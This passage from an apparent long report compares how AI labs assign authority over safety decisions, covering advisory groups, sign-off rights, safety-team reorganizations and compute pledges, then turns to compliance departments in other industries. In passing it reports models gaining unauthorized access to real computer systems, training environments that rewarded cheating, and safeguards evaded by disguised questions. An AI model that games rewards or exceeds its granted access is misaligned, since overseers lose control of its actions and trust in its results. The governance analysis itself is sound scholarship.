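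In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that rule with a judgment by the advisers on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said that repeating the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on was a flawed method. This was a good technical reason, because a model that refuses a standard test question may still answer a disguised version of it. But the new approach requires more inference, which gives more influence to the people who interpret the evidence.

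OpenAI had just changed who those people were. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a company spokesperson saying that a recent restructuring had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Several teams now shared the preparedness work. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the group for two months, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards were necessary. The spokesperson made the group sound like the main authority on severe risks, but the framework OpenAI published the same day gave it considerably less power.

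Under that framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. The chair makes final decisions for the group when needed. Leadership then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

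The group advises leadership but has more authority over the testers. It interprets their reports, can ask them for deeper research and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. The short terms bring in new perspectives, as OpenAI intends, but an adviser who wants a second year depends for reappointment on the executive whose launches the group reviews.

An executive who overrules the advisory group may still have to explain the decision to colleagues. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

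### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several managers whose work it would oversee, such as the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. In September Altman left, and it became an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists the other members as Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

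Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee can also halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured this power in 2025 as a condition of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

The committee does not fit Abbott's settlements neatly, because its members come from different professions and do none of the testing. Management is formally subordinate to the committee, but the directors work part-time and rely on management for most of what they know about a model. Kolter can probably find the weak points in a technical briefing, but even an expert can miss a result that management leaves out.

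### The framework since August 2026

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it had not done so by August 7, 2026, when it determined that the model Astra might have Critical capabilities.

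Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at that threshold. But OpenAI kept only some work on hold, including many Astra workloads, and allowed some training and testing to continue under new security requirements. This was consistent with the framework if those requirements were the missing safeguards, but someone had to decide that they were. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not revealed who made the August decision.

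OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, including one on a revised Model Spec but none announcing a new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, when OpenAI described its new reviews between stages of development, it still referred to the same advisory group and board committee.

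Lawyers have more control over OpenAI's other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Under it, the advisory group, several department heads and executives can propose changes, but the legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. For the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to leadership.

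This division matters because the two documents set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. An attack that might kill 300 people would be covered by the framework that lawyers maintain but not by the advisers' own framework.

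### The difference between consultation and a right to stop a release

A group with a right to be consulted can try to persuade the people who decide on a release, while a group with a right to stop the release has to agree before it goes ahead. In the invented case of the model that finds software flaws, suppose the launch is set for Tuesday and the preparedness team wants two more weeks of tests. If executives only have to consult the team, they can listen to its argument and launch on Tuesday anyway, but if they need its approval, they have to wait until it agrees.

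When a board has the power to reverse a launch decision, the launch goes ahead unless the directors hear about the dispute and act in time. Reversal is also less useful after the public release of a model's weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This matters for Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models.

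A right of approval also changes how people behave before a dispute begins. The responsible-AI worker in Ahlawat and colleagues' study who joined a project three months before launch could only recommend fixes. If the product team had needed that worker's approval, it would have had good reason to ask for advice during the design.

OpenAI's rule against filibusters reasonably aims to stop advisers from delaying a release indefinitely, but it goes further than necessary by allowing leadership to act without them. Indefinite delay would let the advisers veto a release without justifying it, and some releases are urgent, such as an update that fixes a dangerous flaw. OpenAI could prevent such delay by giving the advisers a deadline, and the 2025 framework already has a fast track for urgent reports.

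Even a right of approval can be ineffective if someone else decides when it applies. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed releases. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without this board's approval, and that OpenAI's independent directors did not learn of it from Altman. She also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked, OpenAI's top lawyer said he had not given that advice.

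### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one person much of the work that OpenAI gives to a committee. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approved relevant training and release decisions, interpreted the policy in doubtful cases, reviewed major contracts and handled reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive jointly made the final judgment on a model's capabilities and safeguards, although the policy did not specify what would happen if they disagreed. This joint control gave the officer a stronger position than OpenAI's advisers have.

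Under version 2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards met the matching standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the company no longer commits to meeting the stricter standard alone. Anthropic describes its new governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, but the new assessment leaves more to executives. A security engineer can check compliance with a fixed standard. Weighing a model's benefits to the world against its risks is a broader judgment, in which no profession can easily claim special expertise.

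Risk assessments had already come to rely more on judgment before the rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Who the officer is and what other duties that person has matter more when the assessment is more subjective.

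Anthropic publicly named two people as officer under the earlier policy, both co-founders with senior technical roles. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and in October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed him. Combining the roles has advantages. A chief science officer understands the models, hears about problems early and can get people and computing power assigned to a safety test, while a junior compliance manager might be able to do none of these things.

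But a chief science officer also has reason to want the company's research to succeed. If Kaplan delays a model as officer, he has to explain the missed date as research leader, and he may lose money as a co-founder. Even if he is sincere, he could find the evidence for release more convincing than an outsider would. The usual remedy is for someone without those interests to review the decision.

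The officer's role in changing the policy adds to the conflict. Under version 2, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3, a stricter set of protections, to Claude Opus 4. The people who judged whether the company met the standard had also proposed making it easier to meet, although Anthropic called the change minor and very few companies could stop a skilled employee who already has access.

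The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some of the missing independence, because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and it can elect a majority of the company's board. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic significantly redacts a report on a "highly capable" model, an independent reviewer must also examine it, though GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

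In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too friendly to the company. This is a stronger version of Abbott's advisory settlement, because the Trust can get a second assessment of the risk without relying on management's reports. The Trust can stop the company only when its approval is required, as it is for marginal risk.

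OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Its framework does not require the board to approve the decision in advance, whereas at Anthropic two bodies outside day-to-day management would first have to accept the same argument about competition.

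Anthropic recommends that AI companies whose models can automate large-scale research adopt controls that would prevent even the chief executive from getting around internal rules on using those models. This goes further than the powers of Anthropic's own officer. An officer who works under the chief executive would find such controls hard to enforce.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind divides authority among councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles and advises the teams that run them. In April 2025, the company said Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, co-chaired the council. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems.

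The February 2025 framework gives these councils more than an advisory role. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level to provide early warning, and when a model reaches one, staff prepare a response plan for approval. The company names the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as possible approvers. If a model has reached the dangerous level, Google can make it generally available only after an appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

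On paper, Google's councils have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because they can stop a release by refusing to approve a safety case. The councils divide the work by kind of risk, but the framework joins their names with "and/or" and does not specify which council must review a case. A team could choose the one it expects to be most sympathetic. That choice might be harmless if the same few executives sit on all three councils, but Google has not published full membership lists.

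The councils' leaders also have other responsibilities. Ibrahim helps run the whole company, and Legg has spent much of his career trying to build AGI. Legg's long interest in AGI's dangers makes him a natural choice to lead the safety council, but he still has a stake in the company's progress. King's main job is closer to her council's purpose, though she still works for the executives whose projects it reviews.

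A council's approval also depends on the testers who decide whether a model has reached an alert threshold. If their tests miss a capability, the framework may never require a council to consider it. The public sometimes cannot check this when a model is released. According to Obsolete, Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April 2025, when many people already considered it the most capable model available.

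### Evidence of how often executives overrule advice

None of the frameworks in the table shows how often executives have rejected a recommendation, how long advisers had to read the evidence, or whether advisers changed their advice after hearing that it would delay a launch. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out which safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them and which staff were responsible. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that some staff had the same difficulty as outsiders.

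Decisions about which models get a full review may matter more than open refusals. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The framework OpenAI published the next day left doubtful cases like this to the Safety Advisory Group. A record of the group's rulings would show how many models did not get a full review and who had argued against one.

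Companies could publish much of this without exposing trade secrets. An annual table could list each covered release, the date when advisers received the reports, their first recommendation, the final decision and any dissent. It could also name the committee's members and their other jobs. The first recommendation matters because a count of formal refusals could mislead. Executives who never overrule a committee may respect its judgment, or its members may have learned to recommend only what executives will accept.

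Anthropic set a limited precedent in October 2024 by disclosing several failures to follow its own policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and others left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of the failures posed more than minimal risk. These were procedural failures, which are easier to admit than a disagreement between a safety officer and a chief executive over whether to release a model.

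## Reorganizations and team dissolutions as settlements

A company can change who controls a risk by moving, splitting or closing the team that works on it, without rewriting its safety framework. News reports usually focus on whether the company "disbanded" a team, but readers can learn little from that word about who has authority afterward.

### A test for a settlement

A reorganization settles a contest over risk only if it makes clear who controls the work and the arrangement lasts through the next serious disagreement. Comparing six things before and after the change helps show whether control has moved.

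| What to compare | Question to ask | Sign that the team has lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | What else does the team's manager answer for? | The new manager also owns the launch date or the training run |
| Staff | How many people work on the risk full time, and how senior are they? | Experienced people leave or take on other duties |
| Computing budget | How much computing power can the team count on? | It has to ask another group for each experiment |
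| Access to models | How early can the team test a model, and can it study the internals? | It sees only models that are nearly ready for release |
| Sign-off rights | Does a launch need the team's approval? | Its approval becomes advice |
| Written rules | Who drafts the thresholds and rules on doubtful cases? | Another group takes over the drafting |

Sign-off rights and control of the rules matter most, because they still work when people disagree. Suppose a lab moves a 20-person testing team under the head of model training and drops the team's name. If a launch still needs the team leader's approval, the team has kept most of its authority. If the leader can now only comment, the settlement has replaced the team's veto with an advisory role, even though all 20 people have kept their jobs and run the same tests.

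Outsiders can often learn about reporting lines and senior staff, since memos leak and managers update their online profiles. Companies seldom publish the rest, so most verdicts must be provisional. The test also doesn't establish motive, since a company can weaken a team while honestly trying to save money, and a team can fall apart because its leader wanted a different job.

### Superalignment and its computing power

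OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort. This was unusual for a research team because it seemed to reserve computing power that rival groups could not take.

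The promise was less specific than it sounded. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, over four years, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the total. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the company never set clear measures for calculating the share. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

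These readings differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had 200,000 a year later. On the most generous reading, the team would have 20,000 chips each year, or only 10 percent of the company's chips in the second year. At 5 percent a year, it would have 5,000, or 2.5 percent of the 200,000.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn the team never received close to 20 percent. Its share came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget rounds, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team still published research, including experiments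 in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

A 2026 New Yorker article, as Tech Brew summarized it, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If the pledge allowed most of the computing power to come in the fourth year, OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken it, but it closed the team within the first year. No published figure shows whether OpenAI later gave the missing share to other teams working on the problem.

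Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. According to Kahn's sources, the team lost the only member influential enough to win arguments over computing power. Most said the shortage then worsened, although one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and reassigning them. The Decoder reported that their work would become part of general safety research and that John Schulman, another co-founder, was taking over.

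Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and putting far more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In Abbott's terms, they changed the diagnosis of the problem. If safety work mainly means testing each new model, capability and product staff have a much stronger claim to take part in it than if it means research on systems that don't exist yet.

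By the six measures, the team lost its leaders, its separate reporting line and its claim to a protected budget. There is no sign that it ever had the right to approve a launch. Morris (2024) reported that OpenAI announced its new Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after closing the team, and said at the same time that it was training its next frontier model. The committee did not replace the team's research budget.

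The resignations help to explain why OpenAI closed the team when it did, but not why it had earlier refused the team's requests for chips. Commercial pressure is a plausible cause of the refusals, because chips used for alignment research could not also be used for training or serving a product. But capability researchers compete for the same chips, and without a list of all the chip requests OpenAI refused that year, an outsider cannot tell whether executives treated this team worse than others.

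The reorganization also failed to end the contest. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month Goldman reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left the company.

### Three heads of preparedness

The preparedness team had a more secure place in OpenAI's procedures because the safety framework required its tests, but its leaders did not stay long. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

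Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations. By April 2025 he had left to become, in his words, "an intern" on a team working on health care. He wrote that he had not contributed code for 11 years and wanted to build things again. That is a believable personal reason for leaving, whereas OpenAI itself had moved Mądry. OpenAI said that Candela had helped prepare the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in some way.

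Teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations were already sharing the preparedness work by then, 16 months before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team. In between, OpenAI seems to have partly reversed the change. According to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), Dylan Scandinaro became head of preparedness in February 2026. OpenAI was still recruiting for the team that spring. Business Standard's *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* describes a Preparedness job, paying up to $445,000, for a researcher to study the risks of AI that improves itself.

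Frequent changes of leader can weaken a team even if its formal powers stay the same. A new head needs time to learn which executives will listen and which test results earlier managers disputed. The salary and the recruitment suggest that OpenAI still valued the work and that cost cutting doesn't explain the turnover, though a company can pay its testers well without giving them much say over a launch.

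### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on September 25, 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

By early February 2026 OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team and transferred the team's seven employees. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the transfers. Achiam became "chief futurist", a title that suggested a public role more than control of any procedure.

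Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment beyond a similar name, though several news articles call it the successor, which makes the change look like a second defeat for the same group. Superalignment did technical research that needed large numbers of chips, while Mission Alignment had a broad purpose, a small staff and no published budget. Nothing public suggests that Mission Alignment could delay a launch or write the rules for one, so its members had little formal authority to lose.

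The team was vulnerable because its task overlapped with everyone else's. Policy staff explain OpenAI's mission to governments, executives interpret it, and alignment researchers can say that their work serves it directly. A team responsible for a whole company's purpose has few problems that it alone can diagnose. Closing a team of seven would have saved little money, so cost cutting is a weak explanation. An executive might simply have thought that its members would be more useful elsewhere. Achiam resigned in July, about five months into his new role and after nine years of safety research.

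### The reorganization of July 2026

OpenAI placed all its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026. Glaese already led alignment, according to Zeff, who broke the news for WIRED. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had held the post since 2024.

In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave practical reasons for the change. He wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much less time between releases. This had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, he added that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

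Coordination is a problem when releases come quickly. Testers who first see a model a week before its launch have no time to repeat an ambiguous test, and a shared manager can bring them in sooner. But in his memo, Chen treated the faster schedule as a given and expected safety staff to adapt to it. OpenAI could also have eased the problem by releasing models less often. His promise of a role in "shaping" launch decisions fell well short of a right to approve them.

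The change affected safety groups differently. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Heidecke's work had covered alignment, rule-based reward systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities. An executive from alignment research now oversaw all of it. Alignment staff may have gained influence over work such as misuse testing, even if safety staff as a whole became less separate from the people who build models.

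The most likely gain was earlier access to models, if Chen's promise held. Formal sign-off rights apparently stayed the same, with the Safety Advisory Group still advisory. Control of the written rules is harder to judge. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Others would therefore have to carry out the Preparedness Framework revision that OpenAI announced in August.

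The Hugging Face incident was an early test of the new structure. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the attack to July 11 to 13, just after WIRED published Chen's reasons, so the reorganization could not have been a response to it. The training pause that followed and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against the theory that the merger left safety concerns without influence. But they are weak evidence that the merger itself worked, because an attack on another company would probably have forced a pause under almost any structure.

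The reason for Heidecke's departure has not been established. Zeff reported that it followed the reorganization, and an executive who loses direct access to top leadership may well decide to leave. Gizmodo's generous interpretation was that a young industry keeps finding new points at which it needs safety checks. Its less generous one was that OpenAI wanted to cut back safety procedures to release products faster, though it noted that there was no direct evidence for this.

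Preparation for a stock offering explains the wider turnover better than it explains this merger. Axios reported that a chief revenue officer and a longtime former chief operating officer also left that summer, as Brockman rebuilt the leadership to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One source called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Applications, stepped down for health reasons. Because so many executives also left other departments, the loss of safety leaders does not by itself show that OpenAI singled them out.

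A stock offering can also strengthen or weaken safety work. Executives want to show investors a simple structure and growing sales, but a dangerous incident could ruin the offering. The Next Web reported that 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation of OpenAI soon after it confidentially filed for a listing. A company in that position has reason to avoid looking careless.

### The preparedness dispute of August 2026

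OpenAI denied the Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

Both accounts agree on much of the new arrangement. The Financial Times reported that different senior staff lead the work on different kinds of risk, and TNW noted after the denial that this was not in dispute. Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) says this was the only change to the team. Fame Systems, whose article relies on the Financial Times, reports that he moved to the safety of AI systems that improve themselves, so he would still be working on safety.

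The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times said they worked within existing teams that had absorbed the responsibilities, while OpenAI described a continuing team whose subject leaders share a manager. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Engadget apologized for inaccurate information, while TNW kept its original article below the denial and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Many other articles repeated the claim, but they relied on the same report and so did not confirm it.

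OpenAI's reasons for the change are also unclear. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". According to Engadget's summary of the Financial Times, OpenAI called it part of a "streamlining process" before the stock offering, after Altman asked staff to spend less time on "side quests". These explanations are compatible, but both sound like reasons to do more than replace one manager. Engadget's summary also mentions staff cuts, but TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and if that is right, cost cutting explains little of the change.

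Who combines the results matters more for jurisdiction than whether the team still exists. Suppose a new model falls just below the thresholds for cyberattacks and self-improvement. Each subject leader could correctly report that the model had passed, but somebody still has to ask whether the two capabilities together make it more dangerous than either result suggests. That would have been a main duty of a head of preparedness. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, it falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety department, or to the Safety Advisory Group.

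This arrangement divides the work by subject, which has an advantage over the earlier structure because a biologist who leads the biological work can judge a laboratory test better than a general manager can. OpenAI could answer most of the remaining doubts by publishing who compiles the reports for the advisory group, how many people work on each subject full time, and whether those people can now test models earlier. A staff list would show whether the team had disbanded but not whether its authority had changed.

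### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Other companies had already broken up groups that worked on fairness and social harm. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team peaked at about 30 people in 2020 and that a reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. Microsoft then laid off the remaining members while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company.

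Cost cutting explains the final layoffs well but the October reorganization less well. Platformer reported that John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team after the reorganization that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, which points to commercial pressure. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, the central office that wrote the rules, and said it had increased its overall investment in the field. But it removed specialists who had helped turn those rules into designs. Product teams then had more freedom to decide how the rules applied, unless the central office had enough people to check.

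Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members would join the generative AI product group, while others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible development across the company. Earlier that year, Business Insider had reported that layoffs had shrunk the team and that it had little autonomy because its proposals required long negotiations with other departments.

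Of the six measures, the reporting line changed most clearly at Meta, since most of the staff now worked for the group that built the products they had assessed. If Business Insider's account was right, they had few approval rights to lose. Meta had cut more than 20,000 jobs across the company since late 2022, so cost cutting probably explains the earlier losses. By November, though, it was moving people into a field it wanted to expand, so growth better explains the breakup. The new work may have brought the staff closer to important models but made it harder for them to object to a launch.

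Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the team after its founder, Jen Gennai, left the post, and moving much of its work to the trust-and-safety department. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai moved other responsible-AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, which builds the company's main models, to bring them closer to model development. He presented the changes as a way to simplify the company and help it work faster.

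Gennai's departure may have influenced the timing of the January change, but it cannot explain why Google moved several other teams in April. Competition with OpenAI is a more likely reason that Google wanted to move faster. Google gave more work to its trust-and-safety staff, whereas Meta moved most of its responsible-AI staff into a product group. This difference matters because a trust-and-safety department already has tools and procedures for restricting products. Such a department also tends to attribute harm to abuse by users, whereas a reviewer applying broad principles might object to a product that everyone uses as intended. To judge whether authority moved, outsiders would need to know whether a project still required a review against the principles and who could refuse to approve it.

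### Anthropic's transfer of product engineers

A company can also move people toward risk work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that the company's security team began directing in early April 2026. The team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic's Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle.

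Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The changes included blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data.

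By that test, security staff made a large but temporary gain. They got more people, and their goals took priority over product plans, but the engineers were always going to return to product work. The new access restrictions are more likely to last, because a product engineer who wants an exception now has to argue for one. It is unclear who decided whether a team had met its exit criteria. If the security team did, it briefly had a veto over when product work could resume.

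A separate change that April gave quality reviewers more control over training. Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it trains its models on, faster than it could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly. The company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, and reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of the environments. Every repaired environment then needed a new certificate before anyone could use it in training.

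This sign-off right affects the capability researchers' own work. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Those criteria may matter as much as the certificate, because anyone who can dismiss a warning can let an environment through.

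Anthropic has an interest in presenting this effort favorably. It published its account on August 31, after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and wanted to show that it had been working on security for months. Stopping most new features was a considerable sacrifice, though, and is better evidence of commitment than a new job title would be. The transfer also made business sense, because customers pay for a reliable service and expect their data to stay private, and stolen model weights would help competitors. A company can more easily justify moving product engineers to work that also protects its sales than to research on harms customers never see.

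Anthropic says the effort also failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterward. The incidents it disclosed on July 30 took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open.

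## Compliance, information security and quality departments in other industries

Any large company employs people to check their colleagues' work and has to decide who manages them. Other industries were arguing about this long before AI labs existed. Three of their disputes have lasted long enough to compare with those in AI labs: whether lawyers should control compliance, whether the technology department should control information security, and whether quality is a job for specialists or for everyone.

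### Compliance and the general counsel

A compliance department tries to ensure that employees obey the law and the company's own rules. It trains them, audits their work, runs a hotline and investigates complaints. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, advises on what the law means and defends the company against accusations. According to Baer (2020), companies that wanted to prevent further scandals either added "compliance" to the chief legal officer's title, which gave lawyers full jurisdiction, or created a separate post, which divided the work. Many companies chose an arrangement in between, in which a chief compliance officer reports to the general counsel.

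Lawyers' most practical argument for controlling compliance is attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep confidential requests for legal advice out of court. If a nurse admits to a hospital's lawyer that she falsified bills, the hospital can usually withhold the record of that conversation in a lawsuit. If she tells a compliance officer who is working without a lawyer's direction, the hospital may have to hand over the notes. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the false bills remain evidence in either case. It is a better reason to involve lawyers in some investigations than to put them in charge of compliance, because they can direct a sensitive investigation without running the whole department. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld privilege for an inquiry at the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, in which non-lawyers conducted the interviews under the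 legal department's direction.

Kusserow (2023), in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, argues for separating compliance from legal because the two jobs can conflict. A general counsel preparing to defend the company may want to disclose as little as possible, while a compliance officer may want to report the problem and repay the money. Kusserow is a former inspector general of the US health department and now runs a compliance consultancy, so he knows the field well but also has a financial interest in it.

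Lawyers and compliance officers also each claim expertise. Lawyers are better at interpreting a statute, but compliance officers can say they know more about getting 20,000 employees to follow it. In *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, Rosen, Parker and Nielsen asked whether lawyers have a distinct way of thinking that affects how they approach compliance. For example, a lawyer might see a falsified bill as a liability to contain, while a compliance officer might see a fault in training. Rhode (2020), in *Legal Ethics in Compliance*, criticizes both lawyers who "look the other way" and compliance staff who suppress complaints of sexual abuse. Diepenbrock (2017) points out in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* that Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both had ethics and compliance officers before their scandals.

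The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates fraud against public health programs, firmly supports separating the compliance and legal roles. It advised hospital boards on the two roles as early as 2004, according to Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Corporate Compliance Guide for Boards* (2004). Its most recent position, as summarized in Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), is that compliance officers should report to the chief executive or the board, and should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial department. OIG also holds that they should not give legal advice or supervise anyone who does.

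This is only advice. HHS OIG's *General Compliance Program Guidance* describes itself as voluntary, and McDermott's *New Board Compliance Guidance Prompts General Counsel Focus* notes that no law or regulation prevents a compliance officer from reporting to the general counsel. OIG gains leverage when a company settles a fraud case, because the company often signs a corporate integrity agreement, a binding contract that usually lasts five years, to keep its access to Medicare and other public programs. When Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 to settle claims that it had illegally marketed drugs, its agreement barred the chief compliance officer from reporting to the general counsel.

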